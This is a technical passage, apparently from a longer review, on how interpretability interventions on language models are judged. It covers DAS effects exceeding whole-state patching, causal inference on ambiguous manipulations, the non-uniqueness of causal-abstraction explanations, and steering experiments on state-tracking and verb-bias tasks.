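For any complete set of perpendicular directions, these effects add up to w·Δ, because the sum is the dot product of w and Δ in new coordinates. In the toy network, the effects along (1, 1, 0)/√2, (1, −1, 0)/√2 and (0, 0, 1) are 4, −4 and 4, which add up to the whole-state effect of 4. So patching one part can have a larger effect than patching the whole state only if the remaining parts have a combined effect of the opposite sign.

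To cover many pairs of inputs at once, Tanyel and Ayvaz define the matrix

M = average over pairs of ½(wΔᵀ + Δwᵀ)

The average effect of patching along d is then dᵀMd. The trace of M is the average effect of whole-state patching, and its largest eigenvalue, λ₁, is the largest average effect any single direction can have. These results hold to first order, with w computed halfway between the two activations.

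Take one pair with Δ = (1, 0) and w = (1, 1). Only the first coordinate differs between the inputs, but the output responds equally to both coordinates. Then

M = [1 0.5; 0.5 0]

The trace is 1 and the eigenvalues are 1.207 and −0.207. The best direction, about (0.92, 0.38), lies halfway between Δ and w. Patching along it moves the activation by (0.854, 0.354) and changes the output by the sum of these coordinates, 1.207. Patching along the perpendicular direction moves the activation by (0.146, −0.354) and changes the output by −0.207. The two movements add up to Δ.

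The extra 0.207 arises because patching along the best direction changes the second coordinate, which does not differ between the inputs. Patching along the perpendicular direction has a negative effect because it undoes that change, not because the network has a second mechanism that opposes the first.

Now let w = (0, 1), so that the output depends only on the second coordinate. Patching the whole state has no effect, but patching along (1, 1)/√2 moves the activation by (½, ½) and changes the output by ½. This direction is again a mixture of a null and a dormant direction, and the example is an extreme case of a much more common geometry.

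When w has the same direction for every pair, one angle determines how large the excess can be. If θ is the angle between w and the average Δ, and is less than 90°, then

λ₁ / trace of M = ½(1 + 1/cos θ)

The ratio is 1.21 at 45°, 1.5 at 60°, 3.4 at 80° and 6.2 at 85°. Patching along w or the average Δ gives exactly the whole-state effect, and patching along any direction strictly between them in their plane gives a larger effect. So under these conditions, patching along a mean-difference vector should not exceed the whole-state effect, while patching along a direction trained for a large effect should.

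### What the training objective selects

The network determines the range of effects a direction can have, and where the learned direction's effect falls in that range depends on the training objective. DAS usually trains with cross-entropy, which rewards a higher probability for the source's next token. Until that probability is close to 1, a larger effect always lowers the loss, so training moves toward the direction with effect λ₁.

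An objective can instead aim at a particular average effect τ. If it depends on nothing else, it is equally satisfied by every direction in the set

{d : |d| = 1 and dᵀMd = τ}

This is an equivalence class whose members all have the same first-order average effect on z. It is nonempty whenever τ lies between the smallest and largest eigenvalues of M.

Adding a third coordinate to the example, one that neither differs between the inputs nor affects the output, shows how large the class is. With Δ = (1, 0, 0), w = (1, 1, 0) and τ = 1, a direction (a, b, c) belongs to the class if a(a + b) = 1. The directions (1, 0, 0), (1, 1, 0)/√2 and (0.90, 0.21, 0.38) all meet this condition, along with a curve of others. With 4,096 coordinates, the directions that meet it typically form a surface of 4,094 dimensions.

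The class is also curved, unlike the flat class that null directions give for steering. The direction halfway between (1, 0, 0) and (1, 1, 0)/√2 has an effect of 1.207, so it is outside the class. Averaging two directions in the class can give one outside it even in a linear network, because the patching direction determines both how far and which way the activation moves.

Tanyel and Ayvaz found that three cross-entropy training runs from different random starts reached nearly the same direction, with a median cosine of 0.98. The theory predicts this agreement for any objective that seeks the largest effect, because the maximum usually has a single direction. The agreement therefore does not show that DAS found the model's own variable.

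They also trained DAS with a squared error to match a target effect on each pair. This adds at most one condition per pair and can still leave many solutions. The trained directions typically came within 3% of the target, but their median cosine with the best solution under the first-order theory was only 0.50.

### Results where the reference is exact

The experiments cover fourteen models, with 124 million to 32 billion parameters, and 90 tasks, including subject–verb agreement, sentiment, factual recall and the task with two names. Tanyel and Ayvaz began at the readout, the activation at the last position after the last layer. The next-token logits depend only on this activation, so patching the whole state there has exactly the same effect as replacing the entire input. They call this effect T and use it as the unit.

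Some direction exceeded T in 1,124 of 1,168 combinations of model and task. DAS with cross-entropy exceeded T in 1,096 of those, with typical effects of 1.6 to 3.0 T depending on the model. Most of the exceptions were sentences whose original next token, "ever", was already very improbable, so lowering its probability further did little to reduce the cross-entropy. When DAS started from the same random directions but aimed at T, its effect ended up a median of 3.0% away from T, so the objective accounts for most of the difference.

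In tasks with only two possible answers, the median angle was 79.7°, and the angle formula predicted the largest achievable effect to within about 2 to 6% before any training. The theory fitted one model, Gemma-2-9B, less well because that model compresses its final logits with a nonlinear function.

A rival explanation is that the inputs differ in a second feature that works against the first. DAS might then isolate the relevant feature, while whole-state patching copies both. The agreement pairs in CausalGym, a benchmark that supplied 29 of the tasks, do differ in the noun as well as its number. Tanyel and Ayvaz rebuilt those pairs so that only the number differed, and DAS still exceeded T in all 84 cases.

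DAS still exceeded T on templates held out from training, in all 13 cases of the task with two names. Testing on held-out inputs helps detect directions that work only on the training examples, but it doesn't rule out a direction that overshoots in the same way on every input.

### Results inside the network

At earlier layers, patching the whole state at one position has an effect, G, that is often much smaller than T. Tanyel and Ayvaz measured G at 18,221 combinations of layer and sentence region in six models of up to about a billion parameters. DAS with cross-entropy had an effect significantly larger than G at 16,489 of them, by a median of 0.14 T.

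One example uses Qwen2.5-0.5B and the review "I thought this movie was sweet, I cherished it," with activations patched in from a review of the opposite sentiment. Patching the whole layer 10 activation at "cherished" moves the model's verdict by about 0.1 T, while patching only one DAS direction there moves it by 0.86 T.

Much of this excess involves attention. How strongly a later head attends to a position depends on a score. To first order, a patch changes that score the same way it changes z, with the score's gradient in place of w. A trained direction can therefore increase attention to a position even if the difference between the two inputs does not. When the researchers held all later attention weights at their original values, the effect at "cherished" fell from 0.86 T to 0.09 T. Across all sites, holding the weights fixed removed 58% of the total excess but only 10% of the total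 whole-state effect.

Whole-state patching at one site can miss information that matters only in combination with another part of the sentence. The researchers therefore also patched each site together with one other region, subtracted the effect of patching that region alone, and kept whichever context gave the site its largest effect. At 4,300 sites, whole-state patching still had no significant positive effect, but DAS did. Most of these DAS effects were small, with a median of 0.04 T, but about one in ten exceeded 0.43 T.

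The target affected the result here too. DAS ended up close to G when aimed at G, but it still overshot G at most sites when aimed at T, because the site itself may contribute only a fraction of T.

Patching along even an untrained direction can produce a larger effect than patching the whole state. Outside the two-name task, patching along the untrained mean difference gave 0.88 times the total whole-state effect, and patching along the average gradient gave 0.93 times. Patching along the direction halfway between them gave 2.11 times, as one would expect from the geometry.

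The first-order theory is less accurate inside the network than at the readout. DAS exceeded the predicted maximum at 4,894 sites, mostly because of attention. The comparison with G does not depend on the theory, because the researchers measured both effects directly.

### Reading published scores again

CausalGym, by Arora and colleagues, ranks methods by how strongly their patches change the output, and DAS comes first. The paper also reports whole-state patching as a baseline. Tanyel and Ayvaz divided the published scores by that baseline and found that DAS typically scored 2.1 to 3.1 times as high, depending on model size. The other methods rarely exceeded the baseline.

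They also found that the released code swaps the token positions of the base and the source, which affects 19 of the 29 tasks. After they corrected this in five models, the mean-difference method rose from 58–78% of the baseline to 96–98%. DAS stayed well above the baseline. The correction changes how the simple methods compare with whole-state patching but does not explain DAS's lead.

When the benchmark was rebuilt in six models, essentially all of the lead came from effects larger than those whole-state patching produced at the same places. In one task, the word "No" at the start of a sentence makes "any" a likely continuation later. In Pythia-1b, DAS produced effects of 1.1 to 1.4 T at "No" in layers 6 to 8, where whole-state patching produced at most 0.06 T. A map of DAS effects alone would suggest that the model still depends on that position, although most of the information has already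 moved to later words.

Some published excesses are unreliable. Tigges and colleagues reported a sentiment direction that scored 109.8% at a site where patching the whole state scores exactly 100%. A rerun on the same model gave 114.7%, with an interval from 85.0% to 137.4%, which is compatible with no excess.

Accuracy benchmarks can hide the problem because they count only how often the source's answer ranks first. If patching the whole state succeeds on every pair, patching a direction whose effect is three times as large gets the same perfect score.

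### A check to report with every trained direction

Tanyel and Ayvaz recommend three steps for anyone who reports the effect of a trained direction:

1. Measure whole-state patching at the same site, in the context that gives it the largest effect.
2. Report the direction's effect as a multiple of that reference. Attribute any excess to the choice of direction, and do not count it as stronger evidence about the site.
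3. If only the direction has a positive effect, do not conclude that the network uses the site.

They also recommend repeating the patch with attention held fixed. The whole procedure takes at most five patched runs per test pair. The table shows the procedure applied to the movie review and, in the last row, to the sentence "I heard the doctor use the word vaccination and I felt very". All effects are given as multiples of T.

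| Site | DAS | Whole-state patching | DAS, attention held fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| "sweet", layer 2 | 0.31 | 0.50 | 0.30 |
| "cherished", layer 10 | 0.86 | 0.10 | 0.09 |
| Readout | 2.98 | 1 | 2.98 |
| "very", layer 12 | 0.49 | about 0 | 0.43 |

At "sweet", patching the direction has less effect than patching the whole activation, so there is no excess to explain. At "cherished", nearly all of the effect depends on changes in attention. At the readout, the excess comes entirely from the angle between w and Δ, because no attention follows it. At "very", patching the direction changes the output even though patching the whole state has no significant effect, and attention explains little of that change.

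The check compares effect sizes, so it can't establish whether a direction is the one the model uses. In the toy network, the direction (1, 1, 0)/√2 has exactly the same effect as the whole state, so it would pass. The residual-stream direction that Makelov and colleagues validated with several other tests has an effect of 140.7%, against 123.6% for the whole activation, so the check would flag an excess. That excess doesn't weaken the other evidence for the direction, but it means the size of the effect adds no further support.

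Whole-state patching, the reference here, measures a net effect, so if the model uses two signals that cancel at a site, the patch would show no effect. It can also miss effects that require three or more parts of a sentence together. Patching only some positions also mixes two runs, and in one model, patching two words together changed the output more than replacing the entire input did.

The measurements inside the network cover only patching along single directions in models without instruction tuning. When researchers add a steering vector, they choose how far it moves the activation, so these measurements do not apply to steering.

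Using the whole-state effect as the target for DAS removes most of the excess but still doesn't single out one direction. When w has the same direction for every pair and τ equals the trace of M, the directions of w and of the average Δ are both among the equally good directions. In the two-answer tasks, these two were typically about 80° apart at the readout.

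## Causal inference: which variable did the intervention change?

Patching along two directions that are 80° apart can change a model's output by the same amount, so the size of the change doesn't show which internal variable the patch altered. Causal inference, the study of learning about causes from data and experiments, has exact results on what interventions can establish. Researchers in that field have also worked out what happens when an experiment changes something other than the variable it is supposed to change.

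### What observation leaves open

A causal model usually takes the form of a directed acyclic graph. An arrow from A to B means that A directly affects B, and no path of arrows leads back to its start.

Suppose A, B and C are variables that can each be 0 or 1. In the system A→B→C, A is 1 half the time, B copies A with 90% reliability, and C copies B with 90% reliability. In the system A←B←C, C is 1 half the time, B copies C with 90% reliability, and A copies B with 90% reliability. All three variables equal 1 with probability 0.5 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.405 in both systems, and the other seven combinations of values also have matching probabilities, so no amount of passive observation could tell the systems apart. The same is true of A←B→C, where B is 1 half the time and A and C each copy it with 90% reliability.

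Two graphs are Markov equivalent if they allow exactly the same probability distributions, which means that they imply the same independencies. All three graphs above imply that A gives no further information about C once B is known. The graph A→B←C instead implies that A and C are independent as long as B is unknown. Hauser and Bühlmann (2011), in *Characterization and Greedy Learning of Interventional Markov Equivalence Classes*, cite a test by Verma and Pearl. Two graphs are Markov equivalent if and only if they have the same skeleton (the links without their arrowheads) and the same v-structures (places where two arrows meet at one variable and their starting points are not linked).

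### What interventions add

Setting a variable from outside cuts the arrows into it, because its usual causes no longer determine its value. The table shows how often the other variables equal 1 after an intervention.

| | A→B→C | A←B←C | A←B→C |
|---|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 50% each | 50% each | 50% each |
| Set A to 1 | B 90%, C 82% | B 50%, C 50% | B 50%, C 50% |
| Set B to 1 | A 50%, C 90% | A 90%, C 50% | A 90%, C 90% |

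Setting A singles out the first graph but leaves the other two equivalent. Setting B separates all three.

Hauser and Bühlmann define interventional equivalence for a given list of experiments, each of which sets some variables. Two graphs are equivalent if they allow the same collections of distributions, where each collection has one distribution per experiment. They prove that this holds exactly when the graphs are Markov equivalent and, for every experiment, removing the arrows into the variables it sets leaves both graphs with the same skeleton. Setting A removes the link between A and B in the second and third graphs but not in the first, which agrees with the table.

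The theorem requires that each variable be left alone in at least one experiment. If a researcher sets X₁ in every experiment, a system in which X₂ causes X₁ looks the same as one with no link between them, because setting X₁ removes X₂'s influence on it. An interpretability researcher would make the same mistake if they overwrote part of the activation in every run. Those runs could show that this part affects the output, but not that the formality of a text affects this part.

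Adding a steering vector is a milder intervention, since the steered activation still depends on the prompt. Hauser and Bühlmann call this a mechanism change, in which the variable keeps its causes but responds to them differently. Their criterion agrees with an earlier theorem by Tian and Pearl for mechanism changes to one variable at a time, and they conjecture that the criterion also holds for changes to several variables at once.

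### When the target is unknown

These results assume that the experimenter knows which variables the intervention changed. When the target is unknown, the experimenter has data from before and after the intervention but has to infer what changed.

Suppose X₁ and X₂ are each 1 half the time and agree 90% of the time. After an intervention, X₂ is always 1 and X₁ is still 1 half the time. If the experimenter knows that the intervention set only X₂, the graph must be X₁→X₂, because under X₂→X₁ the share of cases where X₁ is 1 would have risen to 90%. If the target is unknown, X₂→X₁ is also possible, because the intervention might have set X₂ to 1 and separately replaced X₁ with a coin flip.

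The first explanation involves one change and the second involves two, so we would choose X₁→X₂ if we preferred explanations with fewer changes. That preference is an assumption about the intervention that the data do not test.

In a steering experiment, researchers know how they changed the activations but not which concepts they changed. The vector may have changed formality, or politeness and sentence length, or something without a name.

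### Total cholesterol

The closest parallel to this problem comes from medicine. Spirtes and Scheines (2004), in *Causal Inference of Ambiguous Manipulations*, imagine researchers who find that high total cholesterol is correlated with heart disease and recommend lowering it. The researchers don't know that the total combines LDL, which causes heart disease, and HDL, which prevents it. The table gives the paper's invented risks and the share of the population in each group.

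| HDL | LDL | Total cholesterol | Share of people | Risk of heart disease |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Low | Low | 48% | 40% |
| High | Low | Medium | 12% | 10% |
| Low | High | Medium | 32% | 80% |
| High | High | High | 8% | 30% |

A drug that lowers patients' total cholesterol from high to medium could do so by lowering LDL, which reduces their risk from 30% to 10%, or by lowering HDL, which raises it to 80%. Lowering total cholesterol to medium therefore has no single effect on risk. Spirtes and Scheines call a manipulation ambiguous when the value it sets does not determine the values of the underlying causes.

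In observational data, 61% of people who already have a medium total have heart disease, because most of them have high LDL. A randomized trial of one drug would find 10% or 80%, but its data would not show that the result depended on how the drug lowered the total. Spirtes and Scheines consider it more honest to report the whole range of possible effects, put probabilities on the components, or simply answer "can't tell".

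Some effects of setting total cholesterol are the same whichever method is used. In a second version of the example, the risk of heart disease is 10%, 30% or 80% for a low, medium or high total, regardless of how much of the total is HDL. Setting the total to medium therefore gives a 30% risk. The effect on a different disease, which only HDL causes, still depends on the method.

Ordinary data can help distinguish the two versions. In the first, people with a medium total who have the HDL-related disease are less likely to have heart disease, since they probably have high HDL. In the second, the HDL-related disease gives no information about heart disease among people with the same total. Under the paper's assumptions, a search procedure can therefore return "can't tell" in the first case and the correct risks in the second.

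Assuming that manipulations are unambiguous can also produce a definite but wrong answer. The example includes another disease that only LDL causes. The two diseases are independent, but both are correlated with the total, as in a v-structure with arrows into the total. A standard procedure therefore gives the result that changing the total cannot affect either disease. But a drug that changes the total by changing HDL affects one of them.

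### A steering vector as an ambiguous manipulation

"Make the model more formal" can be ambiguous in the same way. Suppose two coordinates of an activation matter, one for courtesy and one for the use of full forms instead of contractions. A classifier's formality score rises by 1 for each unit of either. We also measure how strongly the model tends to correct a user's mistake, using the logit of a word such as "Actually". It falls by 1 for each unit of courtesy and rises by 0.5 for each unit of full forms. Three teams build formality vectors from different example sentences:

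| Examples differ in | Steering vector | Formality score | Logit of "Actually" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Courtesy | (2, 0) | +2 | −2 |
| Contractions | (0, 2) | +2 | +1 |
| Both | (1, 1) | +2 | −0.5 |

Each team could report that it made the model more formal by the same amount and measured what this does to corrections. The three results would disagree even though nobody made an error. The edit itself is perfectly definite in each case. Joshi and colleagues write what a steering experiment measures as

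p(y | do(h := h + αv))

which is the distribution of outputs y when the researcher adds αv to the activation. This quantity has a unique value for each prompt, v and α. The ambiguity arises only when a researcher replaces "adding v" with "increasing formality".

For the refusal vectors discussed earlier, "increasing refusal" described the change in the refusal rate fairly precisely but left the change in the text ambiguous.

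A researcher can check whether the manipulation is ambiguous by building several vectors from different example sets, scaling them to have the same effect on the formality score, and comparing their effects on the outcome of interest. The manipulation is ambiguous if the effects differ, but it may still be ambiguous if they agree, since all the example sets might share a confound.

The medical example has an advantage over the steering example because a laboratory can separate and measure LDL and HDL. The steering example gave courtesy and full forms their own coordinates only because it was built that way. In a real model, researchers first have to decide which functions of the activation to count as variables.

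### Matching a network to an algorithm

Causal abstraction formally defines when such a choice of variables is correct. It starts with a proposed algorithm, which consists of variables and rules for computing each from the others, and a map from the network's activations to the values of those variables. The algorithm is an abstraction of the network if changing a variable in the algorithm gives the same answer as making the corresponding change in the network. Interchange intervention accuracy, the score used with DAS, estimates how often the two answers match.

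An example adapted from Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, illustrates how much depends on the map. The task is to look at two pairs of objects and decide whether the pairs are alike, in the sense that both contain equal objects or both contain different ones. A natural algorithm has three steps:

1. Set B₁ to 1 if the first two objects are equal, and to 0 otherwise.
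2. Set B₂ to 1 if the last two objects are equal, and to 0 otherwise.
3. Answer 1 if B₁ equals B₂, and 0 otherwise.

A different system computes D₁, which is the same as B₁, but never uses it. It computes the final answer, D₂, directly from all four objects and copies it to the output. No separate step compares the last two objects.

One can still find both of the algorithm's variables in this system. Let B₁ be D₁, and let B₂ be 1 whenever D₁ and D₂ are equal. This always gives the correct value of B₂. To intervene on B₁, translate the state into B₁ and B₂, change B₁, and translate back. Here is the result when both pairs contain equal objects:

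| | B₁ | B₂ | D₁ | D₂ | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary run | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| After setting B₁ to 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The algorithm also outputs 0 when B₁ is 0 and B₂ is 1, so its output matches the result of the intervention. The two match in every other case as well, so interchange intervention accuracy is 100%. But the edit works only because translating back rewrites D₂, which already contained the answer. Changing D₁ alone would have had no effect.

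### Counting the explanations of a small network

In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) asked how many explanations pass the usual tests when an exhaustive search is possible. They trained a network with two hidden layers of three units to compute XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1, and then tried two common strategies.

The first strategy is to find a circuit, a part of the network that can perform the task on its own, and then interpret its units. Méloux and colleagues enumerated the possible circuits and tested whether each one still answered correctly with the rest of the network removed. They found 85 with perfect accuracy.

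To interpret a circuit, they looked for a logic gate that fitted each unit, but often several gates fit. Suppose a unit adds two binary inputs, so its activation is 0, 1 or 2. The unit is an OR gate if every activation above 0.5 counts as "on", but an AND gate if the threshold is 1.5. The choice has to be consistent with the units that follow, which eliminates some interpretations, but the circuits still had an average of 535.8 consistent interpretations each, or about 45,500 in total.

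The second strategy starts with an algorithm and looks for its variables in the network. XOR can be computed in many ways, such as "a or b, but not both" or "a without b, or b without a". Méloux and colleagues listed 56 formulas that their network was deep enough to compute, and tested two by hand. They searched for groups of units that could represent each intermediate step and kept the mappings with an interchange intervention accuracy of 100%. After they removed redundant mappings, 159 remained, including some for each of the two algorithms.

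Two circuits count as different if they differ by a single connection, so the 85 circuits are not 85 different accounts of how the network works. The accuracy criterion also uses only the final answer, and comparing the exact outputs might separate some of the circuits. The result for algorithms is more troubling, because two procedures passed a test that many researchers treat as evidence for one particular procedure.

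In further experiments, larger networks were more ambiguous. As the hidden layers grew from two units to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of perfect mappings from 8 to 3,700. These medians exclude networks where the search found nothing. Fewer than 2% of the trained networks had exactly one mapping, and none had exactly one circuit interpretation. The circuit counts are lower bounds, because the search covered only circuits that left out a substantial part of the network.

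Training the network on more tasks had the opposite effect. Méloux and colleagues trained networks with three units per hidden layer to compute up to six logic gates at once. The number of explanations fell significantly up to four gates and did not change significantly after that. The researchers had expected a fall because a network performing more tasks has fewer units to spare for each. Language models are far larger than these networks but also perform far more tasks, so neither trend can be confidently extrapolated to them.

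An experiment on images was meant to address the question of scale. It found 3,209 valid circuits in the last few layers of a network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones. But those layers had only three units each, so the search again covered a tiny network, this time attached to a larger one.

### More interventions can remove some of the ambiguity

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) has an even smaller example, in which extra interventions solve the problem. An input X is 0 or 1. Two units, A and B, copy X, and the output is 1 if either of them is 1. A circuit containing only A reproduces the network's ordinary behavior, and so does one containing only B. Preferring the smallest circuit doesn't help choose between them, because they are the same size and swapping A and B leaves the network unchanged.

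Setting the units individually separates the candidates, because in the table, a circuit that leaves out a unit does not respond when someone sets that unit.

| | X = 0 | X = 1 | X = 0, A set to 1 | X = 0, B set to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Circuit with A only | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Circuit with B only | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Circuit with A and B | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Only the circuit with both units matches the network everywhere. The paper also notes that if some explanation fits perfectly, adding interventions cannot enlarge the set of perfect explanations. The same principle appears in Hauser and Bühlmann's theorem, where further experiments can only split equivalence classes.

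The interventions to try were obvious here. In a large network, one pathway may back up another only in certain contexts, and it is difficult to find the interventions that expose this. Richer interventions are not always enough either. Setting A to 1 when X is 0 amounts to an interchange intervention, since 1 is the value A has on the other input, and the 159 mappings in the XOR network had already passed interchange interventions.

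### Any network, any algorithm

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved a much more general result. They consider maps φ that re-describe a layer's activation in new coordinates without losing information. To patch a variable from input A into a run on input B, one translates both activations, replaces the coordinates assigned to that variable, and translates back:

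h′(B) = φ⁻¹(variable's coordinates from φ(h(A)), all others from φ(h(B)))

If φ is a rotation, this is the subspace patching that DAS uses. The theorem allows φ to be any invertible function, however complicated. It has five assumptions:

- There are at most countably many inputs, as there are for text.
- Different inputs produce different activations at every layer.
- At every layer, each possible output has some activation that would produce it.
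- The network has enough layers and units, in the right order, to hold the algorithm's variables.
- The network solves the task.

Under these assumptions, every algorithm for the task is an abstraction of the network, as long as the interventions use only values that actual inputs can produce.

The rough reason is that the activation determines the input, so a sufficiently flexible φ can compute any variable of the algorithm from the activation. After a patch, the new coordinates often form a combination that no ordinary input produces. The map can translate such a combination back into any unused activation, including one that leads to the answer the algorithm requires. The two-pair example rewrote D₂ in the same way.

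The second and third assumptions are not always true. Sutter and colleagues proved that transformers with random weights almost surely satisfy the second, but their proof assumes that the computer does not round numbers. The third can fail because in some models certain tokens can never be the most likely one, though Sutter and colleagues cite evidence that this is rare in practice.

The theorem proves that a map exists, but not that anyone could find it. Sutter and colleagues therefore used gradient descent to train reversible neural networks as φ. On a version of the two-pair problem, accuracy with rotations fell substantially in the third layer of a trained network, which would usually suggest that the relevant variables are no longer there. Nonlinear maps achieved nearly perfect accuracy in every layer of that network, and over 80% in a network with random weights.

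They also used the task with two names from the previous section, with an algorithm that has one variable, the order of the names. The nonlinear maps reached 100% accuracy on untrained Pythia language models with random weights and 31 million to 410 million parameters.

The theorem assumes that the network can do the task, so it doesn't cover this experiment, where the model has random weights and can't. The patched model still gave the right names. Since the model had not learned to do this, the ability must have come from training the map.

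For one algorithm, which stores a copy of the first object in the two-pair task, accuracy stayed around 50% with every kind of map. Sutter and colleagues suspect that their maps were too small, because the activations do seem to contain the information. So the theorem holds for any algorithm, but people can't yet train maps that work for every one.

### Restricting the map

One response is to allow only simple maps. Allowing only rotations rules out the trick in the two-pair example. If we plot D₁ and D₂ on two axes, the cases where they are equal lie at opposite corners of a square, and no straight line separates them from the other two corners. B₂ is therefore not a linear feature of that system.

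The 410-million-parameter model began to solve the name task after about 3,000 training steps, and the accuracy of linear maps rose along with the model's performance. An eight-layer nonlinear map was nearly perfect from the start of training onward. Sutter and colleagues find this contrast suggestive but say they cannot justify the intuition formally. They also note that linear maps sometimes scored higher than the model, so even a linear map may learn part of the task.

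Whether the restriction to linear maps is reasonable depends on whether networks represent causal variables linearly. Geiger and colleagues knew of no pretrained large language model in which a causal variable had been shown to have a nonlinear representation. But they cite small recurrent networks that store sequences nonlinearly, where a symbol's position determines the size of the vector that represents it. A method limited to linear maps could miss a variable stored this way.

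Geiger and colleagues define a network as implementing an algorithm relative to a class of permitted maps. They accept that without restrictions on the maps, nearly every network implements every algorithm, but they still regard this as a legitimate minimal notion of implementation because the map gives real control over the output. This minimal notion lacks explanatory value, since a good explanation should predict what the system will do on inputs that weren't used to find the map.

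The experiments support testing a map on names that weren't in its training data. When Sutter and colleagues trained a map on sentences with one set of names and tested it on sentences with different names, accuracy was low. Their earlier test had used new sentences with names from the training set. A map that relies on the details of particular names doesn't describe a general procedure for handling names.

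Geiger and colleagues also write that the required maps were strikingly hard to learn, even with multilayer reversible networks. That fits the result for the algorithm that stores the first object, and perhaps the failure on new names, but not the 100% accuracy on random language models, where the maps could be learned and were still uninformative.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* recommends another safeguard, running the same analysis on networks with random weights. In one experiment, linear probes predicted the sentiment of movie reviews from every layer of BERT much more accurately than guessing. But no layer did significantly better than it did in 100 randomly reinitialized copies of BERT. By this standard, the eight-layer maps in the name task provide no evidence about the trained Pythia model, because they did just as well on the model before it was trained.

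These restrictions address the problem that any explanation can fit, but they do not guarantee that only one will. In the XOR network, there were still 159 mappings even though each one assigned every variable to a group of individual units, which is stricter than allowing rotations. Méloux and colleagues also found that preferring simple or sparse explanations did not single one out. They leave open whether uniqueness is necessary if an explanation is useful for prediction and control.

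### Where the parallel with causal inference ends

Most researchers who use causal inference do not know the causal graph. An epidemiologist has to work out whether A affects B or B affects A, often without being able to set either. In a neural network, the order of computation gives the graph. Within a single forward pass, an activation at layer 5 can affect one at layer 16 at the same position, but not the reverse. Anyone with the weights can also set any activation to any value and rerun the computation that follows it.

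Markov equivalence is therefore not a problem for the activations themselves. Nor is there a hidden common cause when a researcher measures the effect of a specified edit, because the rest of the computation can be inspected. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* distinguishes the effect of changing a component, which is identifiable, from the claim that a mechanism resides there, which is not identifiable because several pathways may each be sufficient.

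The graph's nodes are numbers, and no node or direction is labeled with a concept such as formality or refusal. Someone has to supply the mapping from activations to concepts, since the known arrows between activations do not determine it. Joshi and colleagues turn to causal representation learning, which studies when data can determine such a mapping.

Even with complete access to a system's internals, it is still unclear which variables to describe it with. A doctor who could measure and set the amount of every molecule in the blood would know what a drug had changed, but would still have to discover that some of those molecules belong together as LDL and others as HDL, and that the total of the two is a poor guide to heart disease.

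## Comparing an edit with the model's own activations and later computation

Researchers can test any claim that a model uses particular variables by examining its internal activations as well as its output. If adding a vector amounts to making a text formal, the edited activations should resemble those of formal text, and later layers should process both in the same way.

Each measurement gives the same result for a whole class of edits, and combining measurements leaves only the edits in the intersection of their classes. In the toy model of formality, the gap between the logits of "Regards" and "Cheers" grew by 5 for each unit of the second coordinate, so the edits that widen it by 10 form a plane of points (a, 2, c). Suppose a later attention head reads the first coordinate. Requiring the edit to change the head's output as much as it changes between casual and formal text fixes a and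 leaves a line. If ordinary text never moves the third coordinate by more than 1, requiring the edit to stay within that range leaves a short segment of the line.

An extra measurement may also leave the class unchanged or empty. For example, if ordinary text never moves the second coordinate by as much as 2, no edit at this site can both widen the gap by 10 and stay within the model's usual range.

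### A task with a known next step

For most concepts, no exact rule determines what a model should compute after the concept changes. Shih, Winnicki and Darve (2026), in *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?*, trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on a task that has such a rule. The model reads a starting state and a list of moves, writes down the state after each move, and then gives the final state.

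A state has a visible part, with four possible values, and a hidden bit. The visible part depends only on which moves occurred, while the hidden bit also depends on their order. For example, one move flips the first of two visible digits and another flips the second. Swapping the order of these two moves leaves the visible part the same but flips the hidden bit. The task has two versions, based on the mathematical groups Q₈ and D₈, which update the hidden bit differently.

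They edited the activation at layer 12, on the token where the model had just written the current hidden bit. They used the average activations for each state to build a 16-dimensional subspace, which they call a register, that distinguishes the two values of the bit. They then moved the activation within the register from the average for one value to the average for the other, without changing the written token. If later layers compute from the register, they should apply the next move to the edited bit instead of the written one.

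The model's next bit matched this prediction on 80% of new items in Q₈ and 91% in D₈. After edits of the same rank in a random subspace or outside the register, it matched on only about 2%. The result also held in a second model, Mistral-7B, with match rates of 93% and 94%.

The edit might still have pushed the model toward a particular answer. To test this, Shih and colleagues kept the edited state fixed and changed the next move. The model predicted the result of the actual move more often than that of the other move, by 57 percentage points in Q₈ and 68 in D₈. They also pasted in an activation from another run whose next result conflicted with the one required here. The model followed the current move on 80% of items in Q₈ and 90% in D₈, so the edit was not simply carrying over an answer.

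These tests don't rule out the possibility that the edit makes the model invert its next result instead of flipping the hidden bit. In both groups, flipping the bit before a move has the same result as flipping it afterwards, so either kind of edit would pass. It is hard to see how a change to an earlier token could invert the result of every move without changing the state that the move acts on. A task in which the two orders gave different results would distinguish the two explanations.

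A linear probe can decode the current bit perfectly in every version of the model, because the bit is the written token, but the edit worked only in the version trained to write intermediate states. It failed in the original model and in one trained on the same moves with only the final states. This comparison is limited in Q₈, because the activations of the two models where the edit failed predicted the next bit with at most 54% accuracy, so there was almost no working computation to redirect.

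The register had far fewer than 16 dimensions. One direction gave the full effect in Q₈, and two did in D₈. In D₈, the direction with the most variation failed on its own, so variation was again a poor guide to effect.

These tests gave the model the correct intermediate states up to the edit. When the model wrote those states itself, the edit still succeeded on 90% of items in D₈ but only 66% in Q₈, below the 70% threshold the researchers had set in advance.

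### Graded variables, and an editable signal that steering does not use

Some variables have a range of values, which allows a similar test without an exact rule. In *Causal Interventions on Continuous Variables*, Zhou, McCoy and Frank (2026) studied verb bias, or how strongly a verb favors "gave the child the ball" over "gave the ball to the child". They built steering vectors from example sentences with one of these structures. From the middle layers onward, adding such a vector made the model more likely to use the same structure in a new sentence, and the size of the increase depended on the bias of the verb in the examples.

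They then found a direction in these vectors that predicts the bias, and edited the vectors along it. Reversing every verb's bias reversed the relation between bias and the model's later choices, and giving all the verbs the same bias almost eliminated the relation. An edit that merely favored one structure would not produce this pattern across 22 verbs.

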